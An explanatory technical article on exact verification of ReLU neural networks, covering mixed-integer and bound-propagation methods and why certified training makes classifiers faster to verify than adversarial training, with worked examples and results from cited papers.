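# Why certifiably trained neural networks are easier to verify exactly than ordinary ones

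## What an exact verifier does, and the three kinds of training compared

Neural network verification proves statements about a trained network's output. Testing checks only a finite list of inputs, whereas a verifier covers every input in a region, normally infinitely many, and either proves that the network behaves as required on all of them or finds one on which it fails. Much of the work concerns image classifiers, because a change too slight for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate classifier give the wrong label. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example, and they have proposed many defences. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that judging a defence by attacks alone is unreliable, because several defences that looked successful when published were defeated by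 attacks invented later.

A proof has no such weakness, but finding one can take a lot of computation, and the amount depends heavily on how the network was trained. A verifier may take seconds per query on one network and run out of time on another with identical layers.

### The robustness query

Most networks in this literature are ReLU networks. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant to each sum. Every layer except the last then applies a rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), to each result. The last layer gives one score per label, and the network's answer is the label with the highest score.

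A robustness query takes a test input and a radius ε (epsilon), and covers every input that differs from the test input by at most ε in each coordinate. The network is robust in this region if it labels all of these inputs correctly. In the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, each input has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, so the region is a 784-dimensional box, and a radius of 0.1 lets each pixel change independently by up to a tenth of the full range.

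Verifiers usually treat the query as a minimisation. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) append extra layers to the network so that it outputs a single number, which is positive when the property holds. For robustness, that number is the margin between the correct label's score and the highest score of any other label. The network is robust on that query if the smallest margin in the box is above zero, and any input in the box with a negative margin is a counterexample.

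An exact verifier, also called a complete one, would always reach one of these two answers given enough time. In practice it runs under a time limit, so a timeout is a third possible outcome. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that each instance in this yearly competition consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. A timeout is not evidence for or against robustness, because the same query may well resolve on a faster machine or with another hour.

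### Stable and unstable neurons

The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Without them, the network would be one linear formula, and finding its minimum over a box would be trivial. So the verifier first computes a lower limit l and an upper limit u on each ReLU's input x that hold across the whole box. These limits give three cases.

- If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always active, and its output equals its input.
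- If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive, and its output is zero.
- If l < 0 < u, it is unstable: as far as the verifier can tell, it may be active for some inputs in the box and inactive for others.

Always-active and always-inactive neurons are both stable, and the verifier can replace them with linear formulas. The limits l and u are computed and often loose, so a neuron can count as unstable even if its actual input never changes sign.

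One exact way to handle an unstable neuron is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables may take only whole values. Tjeng and colleagues describe the output y of an unstable ReLU with one binary variable a:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ x − l(1 − a),  a ∈ {0, 1}

If a = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 forces y = 0. If a = 1, the fourth becomes y ≤ x, which together with y ≥ x forces y = x. The binary variable a selects which of the ReLU's two linear pieces applies, and stable neurons don't need such a variable.

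If the solver lets a take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, which is far easier to solve. The result is less accurate, because the point (x, y) can now lie anywhere in the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), while the real ReLU allows only the two edges that meet at (0, 0). The minimum over this larger set can be too low but never too high, so a positive minimum is still a valid proof. A smaller gap between l and u gives a smaller triangle and a better bound.

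With U unstable neurons, there are up to 2^U combinations of pieces. Once every unstable neuron has its piece, the network is a single linear formula and the remaining problem is easy. But *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) explains that any exact method that works by telling the pieces apart must, in the worst case, solve one such problem per combination. Twenty unstable neurons allow about a million combinations, and a hundred allow about 10^30. Tighter limits can make some of these neurons stable, and each one that becomes stable halves the worst-case number of problems.

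### Bounds and splits on a small network

Interval arithmetic is the way to obtain l and u that takes the least computation. The lower limit of a weighted sum is calculated from the lower limits of inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of inputs with negative weights. The upper limit is calculated from the opposite limits. The verifier repeats this layer by layer, which is called interval bound propagation (IBP).

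In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) give the example of a small network, y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [−2, 2], so the ReLU's output lies in [0, 2], and so does y. This computed interval is exact, because y equals 2 when both inputs are −1 and 0 when both are 1. The ReLU is unstable, but splitting it into cases would not tighten the interval, because y is 2 in the inactive case and still ranges from 0 to 2 in the active case.

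Interval arithmetic does worse when two neurons depend on the same quantity. In the running example of Bunel and colleagues, both inputs lie between −2 and 2, and the network computes

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂),  y = −a − b.

The task is to prove that y is always greater than −5. Each ReLU's input lies in [−4, 4], so a and b each lie in [0, 4]. Interval arithmetic bounds a and b independently and gives [−8, 0] for y, which is too loose for a proof. The value −8 would require a = 4 and b = 4 at once, which cannot happen because one neuron is active only where the other is inactive.

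The verifier can fix this by splitting the query once, on the sign of x₁ + x₂. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, b's input is at most zero, so b = 0 and y = −a ≥ −4. If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then a = 0 and y = −b ≥ −4. Both lower bounds are above −5, so the proof is complete. The verifier must use the condition on x₁ + x₂ when it bounds b, because recomputing intervals from the original input box would lose that condition.

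The triangle relaxation gives a better bound that would have made the split unnecessary. Under it, a is at most (s + 4)/2 and b is at most (−s + 4)/2, where s = x₁ + x₂. Their sum is at most 4 for any s, so y ≥ −4. Planet, an early verifier built on this relaxation, finishes the example before its search begins.

Branch and bound applies the same steps at scale. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin for the whole query, and a positive bound completes the proof. Otherwise it splits the query in two, usually by fixing one unstable ReLU as active in one half and inactive in the other, and bounds each half separately. It discards every case whose bound is positive and splits the rest again. It also evaluates actual inputs during the search and stops if one has a negative margin, since that input is a counterexample. Splitting the input box also works and suits networks with few inputs,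 but *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) notes that it is inefficient in high dimensions, and images are high-dimensional. The search is exact because there are finitely many unstable ReLUs to split, and no relaxation remains once each has a fixed sign.

The order of splits also matters. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) uses the network y = −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and looks for an input where y ≤ −0.5. If the verifier splits on the first ReLU, it can immediately discard the half where that ReLU is inactive, because x₁ ≤ 0 there, which makes the second ReLU inactive too and y equal to 0. If it splits on the second ReLU first, it can discard neither half, because both contain inputs where y ≤ −0.5. In the half where the second ReLU is inactive, x₁ can still have either sign, so the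 first ReLU remains unstable.

Good bounds keep most searches far below 2^U cases. Tjeng and colleagues counted the cases their solver explored on eleven combinations of network and radius, using only networks trained for robustness by some method. In nine of the eleven, the median image needed no branching. On one network with 400 ReLUs, nine images in ten took at most one case, but the hardest took 103,481, so the average depends mostly on a few images.

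### What each kind of training minimises

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the network assigns a lower probability to the correct label. Natural training, also called standard training, minimises the average loss on unchanged inputs, without using the box around each one.

Adversarial and certified training both aim at the worst-case loss, the highest loss anywhere in the box. Computing that number exactly for every training image would be about as hard as exact verification, so each method substitutes an estimate, and the two estimates lie on opposite sides of the true value:

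loss found by attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from bounds

Adversarial training minimises the left-hand quantity. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point in the box, repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss, and moves back to the box whenever a step leaves it. The result is the loss at a real input, so it cannot exceed the worst case, but a worse input may exist elsewhere in the box. Certified training minimises the right-hand quantity. It computes limits on the network's scores that hold across the box and calculates the loss from the worst scores those limits allow. If the correct label still scores highest, the network is provably robust at that input.

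Three bounds recur in the experiments on exact verification:

- The linear-programming dual starts from the triangle relaxation but, instead of solving the linear program, evaluates a related problem any of whose feasible solutions gives a valid bound, at about the cost of one backward pass through the network.
- IBP uses the interval arithmetic shown above, which is loose on most networks but very cheap.
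- CROWN-IBP takes interval limits for the hidden layers and applies a tighter linear relaxation only to the final output.

Because the bound is part of the loss, training also moves the weights towards values at which the bound is tight, which later helps a verifier.

The two robust training methods now overlap. Mao and colleagues' survey of current algorithms separates certified training that minimises a true upper bound from newer variants that minimise a lower value. One of these variants, MTL-IBP, minimises the weighted sum (1 − τ) × PGD loss + τ × IBP loss, with τ chosen in advance. This sum is not necessarily an upper bound, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. The variants are still called "certified" because they aim to produce a network that a verifier can certify afterwards.

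### Proving and refuting

A verifier can stop as soon as it finds one counterexample, but a proof has to cover every input in the box. Many verifiers therefore run attacks first to look for a counterexample. NeuralSAT, the tool presented in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), runs two attack algorithms before its main search and returns at once if either succeeds.

An exact verifier can therefore finish very quickly on a fragile network. If a naturally trained classifier is tested at a radius large enough that PGD finds a counterexample on its first try for almost every test image, the verifier would resolve nearly all the queries within moments, with almost no timeouts, but would prove almost no images robust. Images that the network already misclassifies take even less time, since the unchanged image is its own counterexample. Some benchmarks exclude them for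 that reason, while others count them as failures of robustness.

Bunel and colleagues stress that the difficulty of a query on a given network also varies with the radius ε. At a very small radius, few neurons are unstable and proofs are easy, while at a very large one, counterexamples are plentiful. The hard queries are in between, where the nearest counterexample is close to the edge of the box or just outside it. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD attacks nearly always succeeded when the nearest counterexample was close to the original image, but their success rate fell sharply as that distance approached ε. For one network design under linear-programming-dual training, the attack broke 4.11% of test images at radius 0.1, and the exact figure was 4.38%. With training and testing at radius 0.4, the attack broke 39.22%, and the exact figure was 48.98%.

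So a failed attack does not prove that the property holds, and refuting is not always fast. *SoundnessBench* (2024) provides extreme examples, networks trained to contain counterexamples that PGD fails to find even with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. A verifier may have to search such a network for a long time before it can refute the property.

A single average time is a poor measure for comparing kinds of training because it mixes quick refutations with quick proofs and depends on the time limit. Swisa and Katz, for example, count each timed-out run as one hour, their time limit, when computing averages. This common convention understates how long the hardest queries take. They do list counterexamples, proofs and timeouts in separate columns, and the difference between outcomes can be large. Oliva, a verifier described in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration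 of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), orders its search to try to reach counterexamples early. Its results on 690 queries, broken down by outcome, show that it is particularly efficient when a counterexample exists.

The same three counts give the two percentages that papers on robust training usually report. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust within the time limit. Attacked accuracy is the share on which no attempted attack has succeeded, so it is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. Inputs counted in attacked accuracy but not in certified accuracy are undecided, and a faster verifier could show each of them to be robust or not.

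## The first controlled comparison: one architecture, two training methods

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake made the earliest direct measurement of how training affects verification time. They tested two networks with identical layers, one from certified training and one from adversarial training, using the mixed-integer verifier whose ReLU constraints appear above. The verifier took about 39 times as long on the adversarially trained network.

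They added this comparison later. The first version, Tjeng and Tedrake (2017), *Verifying Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, was mainly about the method's speed. It timed the verifier on two small MNIST classifiers, the larger with 72 ReLUs, and noted that an earlier solver had needed a median of two to three days on a network of that size. Later versions, up to the one published in 2019, added networks with thousands of ReLUs and several kinds of robust training.

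### The verifier and the two networks

The verifier processes each test image in two phases. In the first, it computes the limits l and u for every ReLU, starting with interval arithmetic and solving linear programs only for the neurons that interval arithmetic leaves unstable. It also computes limits on the ten output scores. If a wrong label's highest possible score is below another label's lowest possible score, the wrong label cannot have the top score anywhere in the box, so the verifier drops it from the query.

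In the second phase, it writes what remains as a mixed-integer program and passes it to Gurobi, a commercial branch-and-bound solver. Tjeng and colleagues ran everything on a virtual machine with eight virtual processors and 8 GB of memory, and limited the solver to 1,200 seconds per image. The queries covered all 10,000 MNIST test images at radius 0.1.

Both networks have two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 100 units and ten outputs. The first convolution produces 16 channels of 14 × 14 values, and the second produces 32 channels of 7 × 7. Each network therefore has 3,136 + 1,568 + 100 = 4,804 ReLUs.

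The first network's weights come from *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Kolter and Wong, 2017). Kolter and Wong minimised a loss computed from the linear-programming dual at radius 0.1, which is certified training in the strict sense. The second network was trained with eight-step PGD attacks, also at radius 0.1. Its loss included an l1 regularisation term, a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many of them towards zero.

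### Equal under attack, unequal under proof

| MNIST, radius 0.1 | Bound-trained | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without any change | 1.89% | 0.96% |
| Misclassified or broken by PGD | 4.11% | 4.10% |
| Shown not robust by the verifier | 4.38% | 4.21% |
| Proved robust | 95.62% | 92.79% |
| Timed out | none | 3.00% |
| Mean time per image | 3.52 s | 135.74 s |
| Unstable ReLUs, mean | 121 | 546 |
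| Wrong labels eliminated, mean (of 9) | 6.57 | 3.14 |
| Search nodes, mean | 1.91 | 750 |
| Search nodes, 95th percentile | 0 | 3,529 |

Under PGD attack, the numbers of images the two networks classify correctly differ by only one in 10,000. The adversarially trained network is also more accurate on unchanged images. Someone who ran only these tests would have had no reason to prefer the bound-trained network.

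The verifier refuted almost the same number of images on each network, 438 and 421, so quick refutations can't explain the difference in time. More than nine in ten queries on each network ended in a proof. The extra time on the adversarially trained network therefore went into proving robustness or attempting to prove it.

At 3.52 seconds per image, verifying the full test set takes about ten hours, which Tjeng and colleagues describe as the same order of magnitude as the time to train such a network on one graphics processor. At 135.74 seconds per image, it takes nearly 16 days on the same machine, although the images are independent and can be verified in parallel.

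The ratio of the two mean times is about 39 (135.74 / 3.52), less than the "two orders of magnitude" the paper reports. The true ratio is larger than 39 because the time limit lowers the 135.74-second mean. Each of the 300 timed-out images was counted at roughly 1,200 seconds, however long it would have taken, and together they contribute about 36 seconds to that mean. The 97% of images that the verifier resolved took about 103 seconds on average, still 29 times the mean for the bound-trained network. For the overall ratio to reach 100, the timed-out images would have to take about 2 hours and 20 minutes on average, which is possible but was not tested.

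### Where the time goes

Most ReLUs are stable in both networks. The verifier could not determine the sign of the input to 2.5% of them in the bound-trained network and 11.4% in the adversarially trained one. Most of the stable neurons in the bound-trained network were always inactive (about 3,130, versus 1,553 always active), while most in the adversarially trained network were always active (about 3,383, versus 875 always inactive). Always-inactive neurons contribute nothing to later layers, so the bound-trained network is in effect a much smaller network around any given image.

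After the first phase, the verifier also had fewer wrong labels left to rule out on the bound-trained network, 2.4 per image compared with 5.9 on the adversarially trained one.

The two networks differ most in the number of search nodes, each of which is one case in branch and bound. On the bound-trained network, at least 95% of images needed no nodes, so all of the roughly 19,000 nodes over the test set came from at most 5% of images. On the adversarially trained network, 5% of images needed 3,529 nodes or more. Its mean node count was about 390 times that of the bound-trained network, a ratio ten times as large as the ratio of the mean times.

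These two ratios differ because the verifier spends very little of its time searching when it runs on the bound-trained network. Of the 3.52 seconds, computing the limits took 3.44 and solving the mixed-integer program took 0.08. Tjeng and colleagues give this breakdown only for the bound-trained network, so the ratio of solving times is unknown. It must be far above 39 unless computing the limits on the adversarially trained network took nearly all of its 136 seconds, which is unlikely given 750 nodes per image and 300 timeouts.

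The network's training helps explain why so few images needed a search. Gurobi starts by solving the linear program built from triangle relaxations, and Kolter and Wong had trained the network on a bound derived from the dual of that same program. Their bound had already proved 94.18% of the test images robust without any search. Apart from misclassified images, the exact verifier had only about 4% of the test set left to decide. It found that somewhat more than a third of those images were robust and the rest were not.

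The verifier in this comparison relies on the same relaxation as the bound-based training method, which favours the network trained that way. This doesn't make the result wrong, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain with a verifier built on different bounds.

In another experiment, Tjeng and colleagues kept the bound-trained network fixed and weakened the verifier. In one version, they computed the limits as if every pixel could take any value from 0 to 1, and imposed the small box around the image only when solving. Solving time rose from 0.08 to 56.47 seconds, and 0.47% of images timed out. In another, they replaced the limits l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, so that every ReLU counted as unstable. On the first 100 images, solving took 133 seconds on average and three images timed out.

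The weights were the same in all of these runs. A network is quick to verify only if the verifier can prove its neurons stable, and the bound-trained network loses most of its advantage when the verifier discards that information.

### The l1 term in the adversarially trained network

The two training methods differ in more than how they estimate the worst-case loss. The adversarially trained network also had l1 regularisation, with a weight of 0.1 on the first convolutional layer and 0.2 on the others. The objective that Kolter and Wong minimised has no such term.

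This difference probably makes the reported gap too small. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) used the same layer design, radius and verifier, and reported about 1,518 unstable ReLUs per image after adversarial training alone but 505 with an added l1 term. The 505 is close to the 546 in the comparison here, so a network from plain adversarial training would most likely have been even harder to verify.

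The ratio of 39 is therefore specific to this comparison and doesn't measure what certified training gains over adversarial training in general. A weaker l1 term would have produced a larger ratio, and a stronger one might have produced a smaller ratio but lowered accuracy somewhat. The comparison also uses only one trained network per method, so it can't show how much the times vary by chance between training runs.

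### Why the unstable count does not transfer between designs

Of the two networks with identical layers, the one with fewer unstable ReLUs was faster to verify. Tjeng and colleagues conclude from their wider set of networks that verification time depends more on the number of unstable ReLUs and the number of labels not yet ruled out than on the total number of ReLUs. But the number of unstable ReLUs can be a badly misleading guide to verification time when the architectures differ.

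In the clearest case, which compares two networks that both had certified training, the network with more than six times as many unstable neurons took about a twentieth of the time to verify. That network is a residual network, a deep design with shortcut connections between layers, trained on the linear-programming bound to classify the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. It had 1,906 unstable neurons per image, and the verifier took 15 seconds on average. The other is an MNIST network with a single hidden layer of 500 units, trained on a bound from semidefinite programming, a more elaborate kind of convex optimisation than linear programming. It had 298 unstable neurons and took 312 seconds.

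One reason is that the count doesn't reflect how unstable each neuron is. If a neuron's input has lower and upper limits l and u, the triangle relaxation's largest possible error in its output is −ul/(u − l), which occurs where the input is zero. This error is 0.5 for limits of −1 and 1, but only about 0.01 for limits of −0.01 and 1. Each neuron adds one to the count, but a thousand of the second kind may loosen the final bound less than a few dozen of the first. If the relaxation is tight enough for a proof, the solver never has to split the unstable neurons.

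The two datasets also differ in how many unchanged images the classifier gets wrong. CIFAR-10 is much harder than MNIST, and certified training can greatly reduce accuracy on it. Xiao and colleagues list a network trained on the linear-programming bound, at radius 8/255, that classifies only 28.67% of unchanged test images correctly. A large share of misclassified images would lower the mean time, so the 15-second figure may make proofs on the residual network look easier than they are.

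At the start of each query on the semidefinite network, the verifier could not determine the sign of about 60% of the ReLUs or rule out any of the nine wrong labels. It timed out on 16.45% of the images, and these timeouts account for at least 197 of the 312 seconds. For 372 of those images, the specialised check from the network's own training method had already found a proof.

Like the 3.52-second network, this one had certified training, but the mixed-integer verifier does not use the bound it was trained with. The mismatch also affects fast checks that do no searching. According to Xiao and colleagues, the semidefinite method's developers found that their check proved fewer than 10% of images robust on a network trained with the linear-programming bound, and that the linear-programming check did just as badly on a network trained with the semidefinite bound. Certified training helps most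 when the verifier's bounds resemble the ones used in training.

Adversarially trained networks are not always slow to verify. The same experiments included a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 units, adversarially trained with a light l1 term on its first layer. The verifier found 55 unstable neurons per image, took 3.69 seconds on average, and resolved every query. The bound-trained network with 4,804 ReLUs took almost the same time. However, the smaller network was trained against attacks at radius 0.15 and verified at radius 0.1, which left it some margin.

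### Removing small weights

Many weights in the semidefinite network were close to zero. Tjeng and colleagues tested whether these weights were slowing the verifier down. Without retraining the network, they set the smallest weights in each layer to zero and scaled up the rest so that the sum of absolute values stayed the same. In each altered network they removed a quarter of the output layer's weights and varied the fraction removed from the hidden layer.

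| Hidden-layer weights removed | Test error | Proved error range at radius 0.1 | Timed out | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 4.18% | 14.36–30.81% | 16.45% | 312.4 s |
| 50% | 4.22% | 14.60–25.25% | 10.65% | 196.0 s |
| 80% | 4.22% | 15.03–18.26% | 3.23% | 69.7 s |
| 90% | 4.93% | 17.97–18.76% | 0.79% | 22.2 s |

The lower end of each range is the share of images with a known counterexample, and the upper end adds the undecided ones. Removing 80% of the hidden-layer weights barely reduced accuracy and cut the mean time by more than three quarters. The network was probably no more robust, since the share of images with known counterexamples rose slightly, but the verifier could prove far more of its robustness. Removing 90% clearly made the network worse, with counterexamples for 17.97% of images.

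The paper's explanation is that zero weights shrink the mixed-integer program and that solvers struggle when coefficients range from tiny to large. Neither has much to do with the number of unstable neurons. Xiao and colleagues also found that this number does not fully explain solving time. Solving time correlated strongly with the number of binary variables and with the total number of variables, but some queries with few binary variables were still slow, and they left the reason as an open question.

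### The threshold just above the training radius

An appendix to the 2019 version shows how closely the bound-trained network's stability follows its training radius. Tjeng and colleagues recomputed the shares of stable and unstable neurons at closely spaced radii around 0.1. The number of unstable neurons necessarily grew with the radius on every network, but on the bound-trained convolutional network it rose sharply once the radius passed about 0.102.

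The loss probably explains this. In the dual bound of Kolter and Wong, the term for each unstable neuron can lower the guaranteed margin but never raise it. Training at radius 0.1 therefore rewards weights that keep neurons stable at that radius, with no added reward for stability at 0.11. The certified radii follow a similar pattern. For each test image, Kolter and Wong computed the largest radius at which their bound gave a proof. For correctly classified images, this radius was around 0.007 on a network with standard training and around 0.1, the radius used in training, on the bound-trained network.

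Two other networks in the appendix, the semidefinite one and the small adversarially trained one, showed no comparable jump. The small adversarially trained network is weak evidence about adversarial training because its training radius, 0.15, was outside the plotted range. The appendix's three networks did not include the 4,804-ReLU adversarially trained one, which would have been the natural comparison. The semidefinite network is more informative because its designers aimed at radius 0.1. Its lack of a jump suggests that the threshold comes from this particular bound rather than from certified training in general.

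The plots show neuron counts, not verification times, so they don't show how much slower the verifier becomes at a radius of, say, 0.11. But they do suggest that the figure of 3.52 seconds may not apply at other radii. That figure is for one network at the radius it was trained for, and verifying the same network at a slightly larger radius could be considerably harder.

Verification can be fast even at a large radius if the network was trained at that radius. Tjeng and colleagues trained the same convolutional design on the linear-programming bound at radii of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and verified each network at its own radius. Mean verification times were 7.32, 5.13 and 5.07 seconds, and no query timed out. However, some of that speed reflects poor accuracy, since the network trained at radius 0.4 misclassified 26.13% of the unchanged test images.

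### No natural training at this size

The factor of 39 compares two kinds of robust training, since neither of the two main networks was naturally trained. The naturally trained networks in any version of the paper had at most 72 ReLUs. For these, the verifier searched for the closest misclassified input at any distance, rather than deciding whether a box of fixed radius contained a counterexample. In the 2017 version, it searched for the smallest change that would turn each of ten images into each of the nine other digits, and the slowest of those ninety searches took more than 30,000 seconds.

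Those times can't be compared with the 3.52 and 135.74 seconds, because a search for the closest counterexample has no small fixed box from which to compute tight limits, and the 2017 experiments measured distance by the sum of the pixel changes instead of the largest one. For ordinary networks at a fixed radius, Tjeng and colleagues report only that the verifier could prove very few ReLUs stable, and they give no figures.

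## How training on a bound makes the bound tight

Tjeng and colleagues compared two networks with identical layers, so the difference in verification time must come from the weights. Certified training changes the weights differently because its loss includes a computed bound.

For one image, let m be the smallest margin anywhere in the box, and let B be the lower bound on m that the training method computes. Then

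B = m − slack,  with slack ≥ 0.

Certified training can raise B by increasing m, which it does by making the network less sensitive to real changes in the image, or by shrinking the slack, which leaves m unchanged but makes the same behaviour easier to prove. Gradient descent mixes the two in whatever proportion lowers the loss fastest. The loss in adversarial training doesn't include the slack, so two networks that compute the same function have the same loss, even if the bounds on one are far looser.

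### The slack from one unstable neuron

In the triangle relaxation, slack comes from the unstable ReLUs. The triangle's upper edge joins (l, 0) to (u, u), so it is the line y = u(x − l)/(u − l). Its height above the real ReLU is

- u(x − l)/(u − l) for x ≤ 0, which grows as x increases, and
- −l(u − x)/(u − l) for x ≥ 0, which shrinks as x increases.

Both expressions equal −lu/(u − l) at x = 0, so this is the largest gap. It falls to zero as l rises to 0 or u falls to 0, which is when the neuron becomes stable.

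The formula also shows which way training pushes a neuron. With limits of −1 and 7, the gap is 0.875. Raising the lower limit by 0.1 reduces it to about 0.797, while lowering the upper limit by 0.1 reduces it only to about 0.873. Slack therefore shrinks fastest when a nearly always active neuron moves toward being always active, and a nearly always inactive one toward being always inactive.

IBP computes the smallest output interval for a single ReLU that the input limits allow. It loses precision only in the next weighted sum, where it ignores that neurons share inputs.

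### Cancellation between layers

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, analyse this loss of precision in networks without ReLUs, where both the true and the computed widths have simple formulas. Describe a box by its centre and a vector ε of radii, one per coordinate. A layer with weight matrix W moves the centre c to Wc and turns the radii into |W|ε, where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. After two layers, the radii are

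smallest correct box: |W₂W₁|ε  IBP: |W₂||W₁|ε.

The smallest correct box is computed by multiplying the matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. IBP prevents this cancellation by taking absolute values before multiplying.

Suppose both matrices are

W₁ = W₂ = [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

and both inputs have radius 1. The hidden values are s = x₁ + x₂ and d = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are s + d = 2x₁ and s − d = 2x₂. The true radius of each output is therefore 2. For IBP, s and d each have radius 2, and adding these radii gives 4.

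If both inputs are centred at 1.5, each output is centred at 3 and lies in [1, 5], so a ReLU applied to it would always be active. IBP computes [−1, 7] and treats the ReLU as unstable. A triangle relaxation built from those limits has a gap of 0.875, while the real gap is zero. A verifier that keeps s and d as formulas in x₁ and x₂ would find the cancellation and avoid this mistake. In a deeper network, though, it has to replace each unstable ReLU with a relaxation, so it cannot track every cancellation either.

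If W₁ is instead the identity matrix and W₂ is twice the identity, the network computes the same function, with outputs 2x₁ and 2x₂, but IBP now gives the correct radius of 2. The two networks have different IBP losses, even though any attack would affect them identically.

Weights can also make IBP exact by discarding information. If all eight weights are 1, both the true radius and the IBP radius are 4, because there are no negative terms to cancel. But both outputs are then 2(x₁ + x₂), so the map has rank one and gives the same result for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1).

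### Propagation tightness and the sign condition

Propagation tightness is the width of the smallest correct output box divided by the width of the IBP box. It is 0.5 for the network that computes s and d, and 1 for the other two. Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes both widths by the same factor, so small weights alone do not raise the ratio.

In a two-layer linear network, each path from input j to output i passes through one hidden neuron k and contributes the product of its two weights. Mao and colleagues prove that the tightness is 1 for every input box if and only if, for every pair of i and j, these products are all non-negative or all non-positive over k. In the example, the two paths from x₂ to the first output contribute 1 and −1, so the condition fails.

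Non-negative weights always meet the condition, but negative weights can meet it too. The condition is still strict. If the d × d product matrix and both weight matrices have no zero entries, choosing the signs in one row and one column of the product fixes all the others, so only 2d − 1 of its d² signs can be chosen freely, or 19 of 100 when d = 10. Zero weights relax the restriction by removing paths, as the zeros in the identity matrices do.

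IBP bounds are far from tight when the weights are random. With independent normally distributed weights and n hidden neurons, tightness at initialisation is about √(π/(2n)). For n = 500 this is 0.056, so the IBP box is about 18 times too wide. The bounds are much looser in deeper networks. For six linear layers with at least 500 neurons in each hidden layer, the result implies a tightness of at most about 0.0002.

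Mao and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, IBP training raises tightness in deep linear networks. They show that tightness cannot fall after a small gradient step on the extra loss caused by the box, which is the IBP loss minus the loss on the unchanged input. Two of the conditions are that tightness is equal for all pairs of inputs and outputs, and that changing the weights changes the IBP widths by a much larger proportion than the true widths. The second condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the measurements on trained networks are stronger evidence than the theorem.

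### Tightness after training

Computing the smallest correct box is intractable for a large ReLU network, so Mao and colleagues measure tightness in the limit of a very small box around each input. There, no neuron switches between active and inactive, so the network is linear and the matrix formulas apply once the inactive neurons are removed. They checked this approximation with a mixed-integer solver on small three-layer convolutional networks. On MNIST networks trained at radius 0.05, the average error was at most 0.5% at radii up to 0.05 and 2.2% at radius 0.1.

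They then compared five training methods on CIFAR-10, using one four-layer convolutional architecture.

| Training method | Use of bounds in the loss | Tightness, radius 2/255 | Tightness, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | None | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| COLT | A tighter relaxation, without IBP | 0.009 | 0.057 |
| IBP-R | Attacks plus a weak IBP term | 0.033 | 0.124 |
| SABR | IBP on a small box around an attacked input | 0.182 | 0.950 |
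| IBP | IBP on the whole box | 0.803 | 0.977 |

The IBP box is roughly a thousand times wider than necessary on the PGD-trained network for radius 2/255, but about 2% wider than necessary on the IBP-trained network for radius 8/255. All the networks have the same architecture, so the difference comes from training. At both radii, the tighter a network's box, the lower its accuracy on unchanged images, which is consistent with the sign condition being strict.

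COLT shows that the effect is largely specific to the bound used in the loss. It is also a certified training method, but its networks remain very loose under IBP. They are still eight or nine times as tight as the PGD networks, so training on one bound seems to tighten another a little.

Tightness depends more on the size of the box that training propagates than on the radius ε of the robustness goal. SABR finds an adversarial input, then applies IBP to a box of radius λε around it, with λ between 0 and 1. When Mao and colleagues varied λ and ε separately on a three-layer CIFAR-10 network, tightness depended mostly on the product λε. With full IBP training on the same architecture, tightness rose with the radius to 0.98, while PGD training hardly changed it at any radius.

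### Why IBP training favours inactive neurons

For a ReLU with input bounds l and u, IBP passes on an interval of width u − l if the neuron is always active, u if it is unstable, and zero if it is always inactive. The next layer multiplies each width by the absolute value of a weight and adds the results, even where the actual changes would cancel. Only an inactive neuron is certain to add no slack, so the IBP loss pushes neurons towards inactivity.

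Suppose the hidden layer in the example above subtracts 2 from d and then applies ReLUs. Since d lies in [−2, 2], d − 2 is never positive, so its neuron is always inactive. Both outputs then equal s, which lies in [1, 5], and IBP computes this interval exactly. The network has also lost all information about the difference between x₁ and x₂.

In a random network, half the ReLUs are inactive on average at a given input. Mao and colleagues prove that this makes a wide two-layer ReLU network √2 times as tight as its linear counterpart. Fewer active neurons mean fewer paths whose signs can disagree. By the same calculation, a random network with a tenth of its neurons active would be about √10, or 3.2, times as tight as the linear one.

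This argument applies only to IBP. The triangle relaxation is exact for both always-active and always-inactive neurons, so reducing its slack does not favor inactive ones. Yet the bound-trained network in Tjeng and colleagues' comparison also had about twice as many always-inactive neurons as always-active ones. One likely reason is that an inactive neuron blocks the actual effects of input changes as well as the effects computed for the bound, which can raise the true margin m.

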